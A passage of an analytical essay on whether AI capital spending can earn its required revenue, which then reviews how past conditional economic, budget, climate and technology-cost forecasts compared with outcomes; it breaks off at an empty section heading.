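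Scenari Economici's *L'illusione da 1.700 miliardi* gives more of the calculation. It puts the two years of spending at $1.73 trillion, the life of a server at five years, and depreciation (the yearly loss in the equipment's value) at $276 billion. This is almost twice the expected operating profit, which must therefore be around $145 billion. After depreciation and profit, only about $50 billion of the $473 billion is left for running costs, which implies a cash margin close to 90%. At a 50% margin and a 10% return, the formula would require $913 billion a year for the same spending.

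A margin near 90% is plausible for a company that rents out computing power, but much less so for one that uses the power to sell a chatbot. Goldman's 15% can't be 15% of the original cost, because $145 billion is only about 8% of $1.73 trillion. It is presumably 15% of the value left after depreciation, which makes it a less demanding standard than it sounds. Scenari Economici adds that a three-year life for servers would sharply increase depreciation. On Goldman's split of 70% equipment and 30% buildings, depreciation would be roughly $440 billion a year.

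The strategists at the same bank estimate that final users would have to pay about $1 trillion a year for the hyperscalers to earn an adequate return while the companies that sell AI applications kept healthy margins. The two Goldman figures are compatible because a customer's payment for an application has to cover the computing the application company buys as well as its other costs and its profit. Someone who compares the spending required of final users with a cloud company's revenue, or the revenue required of cloud companies with final users' spending, will misjudge the gap between required and actual revenue.

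### What AI earns now

Anthropic's prospectus gives the most detailed recent figures for a company that sells AI models. Revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of about $68 billion. Prospectuses for US share offerings normally contain audited annual accounts and unaudited quarterly ones, so the 2025 figure is more reliable. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

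Anthropic has also committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. This is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The company can meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing fast or investors keep funding it.

The Business Times reports that Microsoft and Amazon are the only hyperscalers that disclose AI revenue. Their combined AI revenue is $60–70 billion a year, compared with about $400 billion in combined capital spending in 2026. The revenue figure is an unaudited run rate, which scales a recent period's revenue up to a full year, and each company decides for itself what counts as AI. Adding this figure to Anthropic's revenue could count the same dollars twice, because Anthropic buys computing from Amazon.

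The broader cloud figures are larger. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter and that Google Cloud's sales grew by 103%. But these services include ordinary storage and computing that companies would buy without AI. On the other hand, AI may help Google and Meta sell more advertising, and no total for AI revenue includes that income.

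TechRadar puts total AI revenue at $150–250 billion a year on optimistic estimates. The formula's $1.9 trillion is 8 to 13 times as much, but it applies only after five years of spending at the 2026 level, so comparing it with today's revenue is too harsh on the companies. According to Fitzgerald, the four companies' third-quarter spending of over $210 billion was 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, so the 2024 total was about $250 billion. Under the formula, the equipment they bought that year needs to earn about $132 billion a year. Today's revenue could cover that, with perhaps $20–120 billion left over for other years' purchases.

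According to 金融界's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026), Goldman's analysts think the hyperscalers' spending from 2023 to 2025 is doing well, and that investors increasingly agree it can earn good, perhaps better than expected, returns. The dispute has moved to the much larger purchases of 2026 and 2027, for which the forecast depends on revenue growth. Revenue of $250 billion that doubled every year would reach $2 trillion in three years, while revenue of $150 billion that grew by 50% a year would take more than six.

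### Stress scenarios and their missing probabilities

In a stress scenario, forecasters assume that AI investment fails to pay off and estimate how that would affect everyone else. Bloomberg Economics, in a simulation described by Al Eqtisadiah, assumes that US shares fall by 20%, about half as much as in the dot-com crash. It also assumes that uncertainty rises, lenders charge AI companies more, and a pause in building data centres reduces total US investment by 3%.

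If this happened at the start of 2027, US growth that year would be 1.5 percentage points below a baseline of about 2%, and the economy would shrink for two quarters in a row. Yearly output would be about 4% lower in Taiwan and more than 2% lower in South Korea, because both depend on selling chips. The world would lose about $1.6 trillion, or 1.3% of its output, in the first year. In the model, the US central bank cuts interest rates three or four times.

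Bloomberg Economics gives no probability for the crash and says the results are rough estimates for one scenario. That probability matters a lot to anyone planning for 2027. If growth would otherwise be 2%, the unconditional forecast is 1.85% with a 10% chance of a crash and 1.4% with a 40% chance. The scenario also can't show whether falling share prices would make companies stop building, because it assumes that both happen.

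Berezin comes closer to giving a probability, though only in words. He considers a US recession unlikely in 2027 and calls 2028 a more significant risk, with a possible fall of around 50% in the technology-heavy Nasdaq. The 52% in the survey of fund managers reported by PYMNTS is the share who expect a spending cut, not the probability they assign to one. A spending cut is also much milder than a halt in building. In October, Microsoft had already lowered its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to other companies delivering capacity late.

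People who agree on the crash can still disagree about how far the losses would spread. Bloomberg Economics expects something more like 2000 than 2008, with more corporate defaults but no chain of failures throughout the financial system. Aswath Damodaran, a valuation expert at New York University, is more worried about debt. NDTV Profit reports his argument that the dot-com boom involved little capital spending, so shareholders bore the losses, whereas lenders are financing much of the AI boom. The Business Times reports that bond issues by hyperscalers rose from about $17 billion in 2024 to $194 billion in the first half of 2026.

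Damodaran's contrast fits websites better than it fits telephone companies, which invested roughly $500 billion in networks in the late 1990s. WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of others collapsed when demand grew too slowly. So the earlier boom is a precedent for heavy investment followed by default, and Bloomberg Economics' comparison with 2000 doesn't necessarily mean that lenders would avoid losses.

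### What interest rates imply about explosive growth

Share prices mix expectations about AI with expectations about which companies will profit from it. In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at real interest rates instead, meaning interest rates after subtracting expected inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so borrowers must offer lenders a higher rate. In a simple model,

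real interest rate = ρ + θ × g

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of about 3%, and growth of 20% implies about 21%.

Expecting AI to kill everyone would also raise real interest rates, since people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. Low real rates would therefore be evidence that investors expect neither explosive growth nor extinction. Real yields on long-term US government bonds were around 1.5% in early 2023, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets expected neither outcome within the next few decades. They supported the model with data from many countries, where real rates have tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth.

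This argument is conditional on what investors believe, so even a perfect inference would not directly show what AI will do. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish add that markets are usually hard to beat. Someone who is sure that markets are wrong could borrow at today's rates or bet against long-term bonds, and would profit once other investors came to agree.

Interest rates are much better evidence against investors being certain of explosive growth than against their giving it a modest probability. Suppose investors consider two futures for the next ten years. In the ordinary one, consumption grows by 2% a year. In the explosive one, it grows by 2% a year for five years and then by 20% a year for five. The price of a bond today is the average of what it would be worth under each, weighted by probability.

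| Probability of explosive growth | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 6.4% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth adds only 0.6 percentage points to the interest rate. The effect is small because a bond's payment would be worth much less to people if explosive growth occurred, so the bond's price depends mostly on the future with ordinary growth. Nobody knows ρ or θ well enough to detect the effect, because a slight difference in investors' patience would produce the same rate without any expectation of explosive growth.

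The model also treats everyone as one typical saver. If AI made a few people very rich while most savers feared losing their jobs, those savers might save more, which would lower interest rates even though average consumption was about to rise sharply. General uncertainty about the future also pushes rates down. A minority that expects explosive growth may lack the money to move the bond market, or may be unwilling to hold a losing bet for years until others change their minds.

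Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the link in 2025 by looking at US bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect explosive growth, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model like the one above, this means investors came to expect slower growth in consumption or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, less likely. There were only a few such releases, and other news moved bond prices in those weeks, so this is better evidence that investors didn't greatly raise their growth expectations than that they lowered them.

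Real rates have since risen, and Berezin puts US real yields near 3%, about twice their level in early 2023. In the example, a rise of 1.5 points from 3.0% would correspond to the probability of explosive growth rising from zero to about 24%. But the AI boom can raise rates even if no one expects explosive growth. NDTV Profit reports that heavy borrowing by hyperscalers and other technology companies is putting pressure on long-term bond yields. It also cites an estimate by SBI Funds Management that AI capex will average 3.6% of US GDP from 2025 to 2032, compared with 2.2% for railways in the 19th century. High real rates are therefore weaker evidence that investors expect explosive growth than low real rates are evidence that they don't.

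### The market falls of October and November 2026

In the month to 23 October, the Philadelphia index of chip makers' shares fell by 14% and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell by more than 38%. The Business Times found no single piece of bad news that explained the falls and thought investors had begun to question whether revenue could catch up with spending. Potential investors in Anthropic lowered their valuations of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after it disclosed some of its finances, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

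The sharpest fall came on 5 November, when the S&P 500 index of large US companies lost 4.4%. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) links the drop to midterm voters' support for limits on data centres. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq fell by 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025, and that a fund of semiconductor shares lost 12%. It also mentions rising interest rates, worries about debt and a weak forecast from the chip maker Qualcomm. Korean shares fell by more than 6% the next day, and the selling resumed later in the month.

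These falls do not show whether the investment will pay off, because the equipment bought in 2026 has to earn its revenue from about 2027 to 2031. Share prices reflect expectations of that revenue, but also many other things. When prices fell, AMD had just reported that its data-centre sales had more than doubled, and Intel's had grown by 78%. A fall in share prices can still make it harder for the investment to pay off. If investors began to require a return of 15% instead of 10%, the revenue needed for one year's spending of $725 billion would rise from $383 billion to $433 billion.

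Limits on construction could benefit companies that already own data centres, because computing power sells for more when it is scarce. Revenue per data centre could therefore rise after such limits cause share prices to fall, but would probably drop after a fall caused by weak demand.

The condition of the Bloomberg Economics scenario had not been met in early November either. The one-day fall of 4.4% was well short of 20%, and the companies had just confirmed most of their spending plans. The market falls are weak evidence about which countries are exposed. SBI Funds reports monthly losses of 16.2% for Korean shares and 5.7% for Taiwanese ones, whereas in the scenario Taiwan's economy suffers more. But share prices and GDP measure different things, and Korean shares had led the gains earlier in the year.

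October and November give conflicting evidence about the interest-rate argument. US government bonds rallied in October as AI shares fell, even though inflation was rising. This would be expected if investors had become less confident of fast growth, but investors also tend to buy government bonds when they are frightened. In November, news reports named rising interest rates among the causes of the fall in shares, so rates may have been driving expectations about AI companies instead of reflecting them.

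The claim that falling AI shares lead to lower capex is closer to being tested. By late November, the chip index had fallen far enough from its June record that some versions of the condition may already hold. It is not yet clear whether capex will fall. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in sales for the final quarter suggests that orders had not slowed by mid-November, but companies place such orders months ahead, so the hyperscalers' 2027 budgets will be better evidence.

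Berezin notes that share prices have historically peaked 6 to 12 months before capital spending. If the chip index's June record was the peak for AI shares, he would therefore expect AI capex to peak between December 2026 and June 2027. Goldman's strategists expect capex to keep rising into 2028. Berezin doesn't think the rise in share prices is over, so he could accept the historical pattern and still expect a later peak in spending.

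## How conditional economic forecasts have fared

It is too early to judge forecasts about AI investment in 2027 and 2028, but central banks, finance ministries and budget offices have published conditional forecasts for decades, and many of these can now be judged. Comparing the forecast with the outcome isn't enough, because the condition rarely comes true exactly. If a central bank assumes stable energy prices, but they soar and inflation exceeds its forecast, the cause may be the energy prices, the bank's understanding of the economy, or both.

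### Splitting the error

The usual method is to rerun the forecast. An analyst takes the forecaster's original model, replaces the assumed inputs with the ones that occurred, and changes nothing else. If M(a) is the forecast with the assumed inputs, M(r) is the forecast with the real ones and Y is the outcome, then

Y − M(a) = [M(r) − M(a)] + [Y − M(r)]

The first bracket is the error from wrong inputs and the second is the error from the model.

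Suppose a central bank forecasts inflation of 2.5%, assuming flat energy prices and an interest rate of 1%. In its model, every 10% rise in energy prices adds 0.6 percentage points to inflation, and each percentage point added to the interest rate subtracts 0.25. Energy prices then rise by 50%, the bank raises its rate to 3%, and inflation reaches 7%.

| Step | Inflation |
|---|---|
| Original forecast | 2.5% |
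| Add the effect of higher energy prices | +3.0 points |
| Add the effect of the higher interest rate | −0.5 points |
| Rerun forecast | 5.0% |
| Outcome | 7.0% |

The forecast was 4.5 percentage points too low. Wrong inputs account for 2.5 points of the error and the model for the other 2.0. An analyst who corrected only the energy prices would get a forecast of 5.5% and put the model's error at 1.5 points, which understates it by 0.5 points.

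The model's share is what remains, so it includes officials' manual adjustments and surprises outside the list of inputs, such as a pandemic. A forecaster who can add inputs to the list afterwards can make the model look as good as she likes, so she should publish the list with the forecast. The rerun also relies on the model's estimate of the causal effect of a higher interest rate on inflation, which may be wrong.

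Outsiders can rarely rerun an official forecast, because they would need the model, all the assumed inputs, the data as they stood at the time and a record of the manual adjustments. Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, call central-bank forecasts "heavily judgmental" because officials combine the results of many models and analysts subjectively. The Bank of England has become more open. Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from forecast errors*, describe free software from the Bank for running statistical tests on its past forecasts. But the software doesn't include the reruns with corrected inputs, so the public still depends on the Bank's staff for those.

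### Forecasts on an assumed interest rate

Central banks make conditional forecasts partly because inflation depends on the interest rate, which they set, and their staff may not want to predict what their own policymakers will decide. For many years, staff at the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England often assumed that the rate would stay roughly where it was, even when investors clearly expected it to move.

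Around 2000, the Bank of England's forecasts assumed a constant interest rate, yet they tended to show inflation returning to target within about two years. Taken literally, the forecasts meant that policymakers would never need to change the rate to meet their target, but policymakers changed it often.

Researchers usually test a forecaster by asking whether anything she knew at the time predicts her later errors. If so, she failed to use some of her information. Faust and Wright adapted this test to conditional forecasts. For a single quarter, a simplified version is

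forecast error = γ × (information known at the time) + β × (assumed rate − expected rate) + unpredictable error

The β term removes the part of the error that comes from assuming an interest rate the bank didn't expect. If γ is zero, the bank used its information well. The full test includes the gap between assumed and expected rates in every quarter up to the outcome.

Banks seldom publish the rate they expect, so Faust and Wright first used market prices instead, which works only if the bank and the markets expect the same rate. They tested 85 Federal Reserve forecasts from 1988 to 1999 and 22 Bank of England forecasts from 1998 to 2003, and found signs that both banks had failed to use some available information. They also found that ignoring the assumed interest rate was misleading. Known information often seemed to explain 15–30% of the variation in the Federal Reserve's errors when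 the extra term was left out, but much less when it was included.

When Faust and Wright dropped the assumption that banks and markets agreed, most of the evidence against the banks disappeared, and none remained against the Bank of England. Its forecasts could still have been poor, because 22 forecasts are too few to reveal anything but a large fault. In the version published in 2008, Faust and Wright conclude that poor forecasts may go unnoticed for longer when a central bank publishes conditional rather than unconditional forecasts. In *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, Clark and McCracken (2015) note that there has been little work on evaluating conditional forecasts, even though central banks make them routinely.

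The Bank of England now assumes that its interest rate will follow the path that markets expect. It also uses market expectations for world interest rates, exchange rates and energy prices, and assumes that the government will follow its announced budget plans. These assumptions can contradict one another. If investors expect the government to spend more than it has announced, they may expect higher interest rates. The Bank's forecast then includes the higher rates but not the extra spending that explains them, so its growth forecast is too low.

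### What the Bank of England learned from its inflation forecasts

UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bank of England (2024) published his 12 recommendations and committed the Bank to acting on all of them. One was that staff should regularly explain large forecast errors, particularly those that surprises in the usual inputs do not account for. These errors correspond to the second bracket in the identity above.

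The first full result comes from the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). Bank staff used models to estimate what the mid-2021 forecasts would have been if forecasters had known about later events. Higher energy prices explain about half of the error at the peak, and other global factors most of the rest. The Bank also raised its interest rate further than markets had expected, which held inflation down and hid part of the error, as in the invented example.

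After 2022, the Bank's forecasts for inflation and wages a year or more ahead were repeatedly too low, and the energy and global shocks do not fully explain the errors. Staff suspect that high inflation pushed up wages, which then kept inflation high, and that firms and workers may have changed how they set prices and pay. The smaller, less noticed misses are therefore better evidence about the model than the most embarrassing one, which came mostly from its inputs.

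This favourable verdict on the peak is the Bank's assessment of its own forecasts, and it depends partly on what counts as an input. Energy prices were on the Bank's list of assumptions, but the list it gives for its current forecasts does not include world export prices, which rose with supply-chain problems. A stricter judge might have expected the Bank to foresee some of that rise.

A simpler check for outsiders is to compare forecasters who faced the same surprises. Over the past decade, the Bank's forecasts were at least as accurate as the average outside forecaster and several statistical models, all of which did worse after 2020. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) similarly finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate compared with common benchmarks. The comparison shows that the Bank was not unusually bad, though every forecaster could share the same mistake.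 It also doesn't excuse persistent errors in one direction, such as the Bank's overprediction of unemployment since 2015, a period that includes several calm years.

The Bank has since improved how its model handles energy and now assumes that interest rates affect the economy faster. Policymakers also see more scenarios and alternative interest-rate paths. The published forecast used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement", but is now a baseline that a majority of members consider reasonable. That is probably a more honest description of a forecast shared by nine people, but it makes any one of them harder to hold responsible for an error.

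### Budget offices and changes in the law

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) must generally assume that current laws on taxes and spending stay in force, even when Congress is widely expected to change them. When it revises a projection, it sorts the changes into three groups. Legislative changes come from new laws. Economic changes come from growth, inflation or interest rates that differ from its forecast. Technical changes cover everything else, such as people paying less tax than expected on a given income. CBO is responsible for the economic and technical errors, but not for the legislative ones, which come from the laws it had to assume.

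In January 2001, CBO projected budget surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion for 2002–2011. The government instead ran deficits totalling $6.1 trillion, a swing of $11.7 trillion. CBO later attributed roughly 70% of the swing to new laws, including tax cuts, war spending and interest on the extra debt. It would be unfair to blame CBO for those, but the rest of the swing, more than $3 trillion, was still over half the projected surplus.

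The three groups overlap somewhat. If a tax cut makes the economy grow faster, some of the extra revenue may count as an economic change even though the law caused it. A budget office can estimate this effect only with a model, which may be wrong.

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) likewise assumes that the government will follow its announced policies. It separates the effects of later policy changes from errors in forecasting the economy and errors in estimating the taxes and spending that a given economy would produce. Its forecasts can change a lot between editions. According to HM Treasury (2016), the OBR revised its forecasts of underlying government borrowing by an average of 0.5% of GDP each time it published a new set. This figure measures how much the forecasts changed, not how far they were from the outcome.

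### Unemployment with and without the 2009 stimulus

On 10 January 2009, two advisers to President-elect Obama, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein (the economist who called an AI bubble probable in 2026), published a projection of US unemployment with and without a package of tax cuts and government spending. They assumed a package of slightly over $775 billion. Using multipliers, which give the rise in GDP for each dollar of spending or tax cuts, they estimated that it would raise GDP by 3.7% by the end of 2010. They converted this to 3.7 million jobs using the rule of thumb that every 1% of GDP is worth about a million jobs.

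The condition was met almost exactly. The package that became law in February 2009 was worth $787 billion, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Estimates of Job Creation from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act*. But unemployment was higher than in either projection.

| Unemployment at the end of 2010 | Rate |
|---|---|
| Projected with the stimulus | 7.0% |
| Projected without it | 8.8% |
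| Actual, with the stimulus | about 9.5% |

Critics saw high unemployment as proof that the stimulus had failed. *As Romer/Bernstein Report Reaches Its First Birthday* (2010) contrasts the promise of three to four million jobs with an unemployment rate of 10% in December 2009. But the actual rate can only be compared directly to the 7.0% projected with the stimulus. The projection and the actual rate may differ because Romer and Bernstein were wrong about the economy without a stimulus (the baseline) or about how much the stimulus would help (the effect).

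error in the projection = error in the baseline + error in the effect

The total error was 2.5 points, but nobody can observe what unemployment would have been without the stimulus. The table shows how the split of that error depends on the stimulus's actual effect.

| True effect of the stimulus on unemployment | Rate without the stimulus | Error in the baseline | Error in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
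| Lowered it by 1.8 points, as projected | 11.3% | 2.5 points | 0 |
| Lowered it by 0.7 points | 10.2% | 1.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Did nothing | 9.5% | 0.7 points | 1.8 points |
| Raised it by 0.7 points | 8.8% | 0 | 2.5 points |

The baseline was too low unless the stimulus raised unemployment by 0.7 points or more. The outcome is therefore much stronger evidence about the baseline than about the stimulus's effect, because it is compatible with a stimulus that worked exactly as projected and with one that did nothing.

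There is independent evidence that the baseline was wrong. The Council of Economic Advisers (2009) reports that the economy was losing over half a million jobs a month by November 2008 and almost three-quarters of a million in January 2009, when the projection came out. Early official figures also understated the downturn. Statisticians first estimated that GDP had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, and later revised this to more than 8%. Romer and Bernstein warned in an endnote that some forecasters expected unemployment of up to 11% without action. But they published a range only for the jobs the stimulus would create (3.3 to 4.1 million), although the baseline was at least as uncertain.

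CBO's *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act on Employment* describes how the agency made its own estimates of the effect by combining records of the money spent with estimates of the law's other effects on spending and revenue. For the last quarter of 2010, CBO estimated that the stimulus had lowered unemployment by 0.7 to 1.9 points, so Romer and Bernstein's projection of 1.8 was near the top of the range. This is only limited support for their projection, because CBO also relied on multipliers, and both estimates would be wrong if the multipliers were.

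Two weeks before the president signed the stimulus law, congressional staff objected in the Joint Economic Committee's *Romer and Bernstein Analysis of Stimulus Effects* (2009) that the projection provided "no useful standard" for measuring results. They were right that nobody could check the number of jobs "created or saved" by counting jobs. A better test was to compare states that received more money per person with states that received less, as economists later did. Such comparisons need no forecast of the national economy, but they miss any effect that the stimulus had on all states equally.

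### The recession that did not follow the 2016 referendum

In May 2016, a month before the UK voted on whether to leave the European Union, HM Treasury published two scenarios for the two years after a vote to leave. In each scenario, firms would prepare for a future with less trade, uncertainty would delay spending, and falling asset prices and higher borrowing costs would make both problems worse. The Treasury's economists put estimates of these effects into a widely used model of the world economy.

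In the milder "shock" scenario, GDP after two years was 3.6% lower than it would have been after a vote to remain, and unemployment was 520,000 higher. In the "severe shock" scenario, the figures were 6.0% and 820,000. The Treasury gave neither scenario a probability. The baseline was the OBR's March 2016 forecast, which assumed the UK would stay in the EU. The last column of the table gives the first official estimates of what happened after the vote to leave.

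| Quarterly GDP growth (%) | Baseline (remain) | Shock | Severe shock | First official estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Q3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2016 Q4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2017 Q1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2017 Q2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2017 Q3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 2017 Q4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 2018 Q1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2018 Q2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
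| Two-year total | 4.4 | 0.4 | −2.0 | 3.1 |

There was no recession, and unemployment fell from 4.9% in mid-2016 to 4.0% two years later. The Treasury's forecast for the pound was more accurate. It expected a 12% fall in the shock scenario, and the pound fell 10% to 15% in the months after the vote. Inflation then rose, as the Treasury had also predicted.

The recession in the shock scenario depended on very small changes in GDP. The economist Andrew Lilico pointed out in *The Spectator* that it consisted of four quarters in which GDP shrank by 0.1%, a smaller change than statisticians can reliably measure. If GDP had instead shrunk by 0.2% in the first and third quarters and stayed flat in the others, the economy would have lost the same output without a recession, which by the usual definition requires two consecutive quarters of decline. The actual forecast error was much larger than these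 margins. The economy grew by about 1.7% in the first year, when the Treasury had expected it to shrink by 0.4%.

Defenders of the forecast said two of its assumptions had not held. The Treasury had assumed that the Bank of England would leave its interest rate unchanged, but in August 2016 the Bank cut it from 0.5% to 0.25% and began buying more bonds. The Treasury had also noted the prime minister's statement that voters would expect the formal process of leaving, under Article 50 of the EU treaty, to start straight away. He resigned, and his successor did not start the process until March 2017.

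It is fair to adjust the forecast for the interest-rate cut, because the Treasury had listed the rate as an assumption. But the cut probably explains only part of the error. After two years, GDP was about 2.7% higher than in the shock scenario, which is a large gap to attribute to a quarter-point cut and some bond purchases. The Treasury also had not presented its assumption as pessimistic. It said the direction of the Bank's response was unclear, because a weaker pound would raise inflation while weaker demand would lower it, and that a different assumption might make the effect on GDP worse.

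The delay in triggering Article 50 is a weaker defence. The Treasury expected firms and households to react to the result of the referendum, not to the formal notice. It expected uncertainty to rise immediately and stay high for two years. The delay might even have prolonged that uncertainty.

A rerun would also have to deal with assumptions that were really predictions. The Treasury assumed that companies' borrowing costs would rise by 1.3 percentage points and estimated that share prices would immediately fall by about 20%. The main index of large UK companies fell by less than 6% over two days, recovered within a week and ended the year higher than before the vote. Entering the actual share prices and borrowing costs would remove much of the predicted slump. But the Treasury had predicted that the vote itself would cause the market turmoil, so its absence is an error in the forecast rather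 than an unmet condition. The interest rate can be treated as a condition because the Bank could choose it.

The recession didn't happen, but the vote may still have reduced growth. Born and colleagues (2019) compared the UK with a weighted combination of other countries whose economies had moved closely with it before the referendum. They estimated that the vote had reduced GDP by 1.7–2.5% by the end of 2018. That is roughly half to two-thirds of the effect in the shock scenario, over a period six months longer.

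This estimate makes it possible to split the error into baseline and effect, as with the US stimulus. If the vote cost 2% of GDP by mid-2018, the economy would have grown by about 5.2% without it, instead of 3.1%. On that assumption, the OBR's baseline of 4.4% was about 0.8 points too low, and the other 1.9 points of the error came from overestimating the effect of the vote. The Treasury was probably right about the direction of the effect, but its estimate of the size seems to have been a larger problem than the baseline, whereas in the US a bad baseline could have hidden a good estimate of the effect.

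The Treasury described its analysis in the document as scenarios compared with a baseline, not an attempt to forecast the economy. But in its press notice, it told the public that the vote would "push the UK into recession", which is a forecast. The National Audit Office's *HM Treasury's economic analysis in the lead up to the referendum* examined the Treasury's systems and processes, not its assumptions and results, so it does not settle the matter.

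### Old climate projections and real emissions

Climate scientists have had more success in separating wrong inputs from wrong models. A climate projection uses a physical model to forecast warming conditional on future emissions, which depend on economic growth and government policy. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. They first compared projected with observed warming, without correcting for mistakes about emissions. Ten of the 17 were consistent with the observations.

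They then allowed for the wrong inputs by using radiative forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere produces a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre, so each projection implies a warming for that amount:

implied warming for doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

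Suppose a projection showed 0.81°C of warming from 1.8 watts of additional forcing, but the world then warmed by 0.54°C with 1.2 watts. The projection overstated both the warming and the forcing by half, so both pairs of numbers imply about 1.7°C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide. The model was right about how the climate responds to forcing, and its projection was too high because people emitted less than it assumed.

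A 1988 projection by the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues is similar to this example. Their middle scenario had about 50% more warming than occurred, largely because they expected more methane and more of the refrigerant gases that governments later restricted to protect the ozone layer. After the adjustment for forcing, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations. The adjustment doesn't always make a model look better, since a model that combined too little forcing with too strong a response could get the temperature right and still fail the adjusted comparison.

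Hausfather and colleagues could do this without running any of the old models, because over a few decades global temperature rises roughly in proportion to total forcing. The old papers reported the forcing they assumed or enough detail to reconstruct it, and other scientists have independently estimated the real forcing. No single input dominates GDP or unemployment in this way. The economy's response to an input can also change while economists are measuring it, as the Bank of England suspects happened with wages after 2022, whereas publishing a forecast doesn't change how carbon dioxide traps heat.

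The 17 projections are not independent tests, because many of the models share the same physics and all were tested over overlapping decades on one planet. Estimates of past forcing are also uncertain, especially for the particles that cool the climate, so a fairly wide range of models can count as consistent. The result is also limited to global average temperature, which is easier to project than rainfall or temperature in a particular region.

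## How conditional technology and AI forecasts have fared

Forecasts about technology often come from a single formula, so they are easier to check than forecasts of inflation or unemployment. One of the best-tested formulas is Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production. Under the law, the cost of making one unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. This gives a conditional forecast of how far the cost will fall if cumulative production grows by a given amount.

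### Wright's law and a simple time trend

The formula is

future cost / present cost = (future cumulative production / present cumulative production)^ω

The exponent ω is negative for anything that gets cheaper as producers gain experience. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey et al., 2017) estimates it at −0.380 for solar panels. Each doubling of cumulative production therefore multiplies the cost by 2^−0.380, or 0.77, so a panel that costs $1 today would cost 77 cents after one doubling and 59 cents after two. The paper's estimates imply that a doubling cuts the cost of transistors by about 44% and wind turbines by only 5%.

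Lafond and colleagues tested the law by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from old data and comparing them with what happened next. They used records for 51 products and technologies, from hard disks to beer. For each run of six years, they estimated ω from those years alone and forecast the cost in every later year on record. They used actual production figures for the later years, so the test shows how well the law works when the condition is known exactly.

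They compared Wright's law with a simpler formula, which they call Moore's law after the trend in computer chips. Under this formula, cost falls by the same percentage every year, however much the industry produces. Forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly more accurate, even though they used the actual figures for future production. When one formula missed badly, the other usually missed by a similar amount in the same direction.

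Forecasts based on cumulative production and forecasts based on time perform alike because most of these industries grew steadily, so cumulative production rose at an almost constant rate. For solar panels, cumulative production grew by about 37% a year while the price fell by about 11%. Dividing the logarithmic rate of price change by that of production growth gives −0.121 / 0.318 = −0.38, the exponent in Wright's law.

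Nagy and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2013 with 62 technologies. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law produces the best forecasts "but Moore's law is not far behind". They also found that errors grow in a regular way as forecasts look further ahead. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used this regularity to work out in advance how wrong a time-trend forecast is likely to be. Lafond and colleagues did the same for Wright's law. If production grows steadily and yearly surprises are independent, then

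typical error = σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

Here σ is the size of a typical yearly surprise, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. For solar panels, σ is 0.145 and m is 40. Ten years ahead, the typical error is 0.51 in natural logarithms, so the actual price could easily be the forecast multiplied or divided by 1.7.

The formulas give very different forecasts if growth slows. Suppose cumulative production of solar panels grew by only 10% a year for a decade. Wright's law implies that panels would become 30% cheaper, while the time trend implies 70%. The historical data contain few such slowdowns, so they can't show clearly which formula is right. They support the forecast that costs will keep falling if an industry keeps growing, but they are much weaker evidence that a government could make a technology cheaper by buying more of it. Falling prices probably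 caused some of the growth in production, since people buy more of a product when its price falls.

The sample also leaves out failures. Lafond and colleagues started from technologies with a significant rate of improvement, mostly ones that already had a published experience curve. A forecaster who applies the law to a new technology doesn't yet know whether that technology belongs in this group.

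### Solar projections that stayed flat

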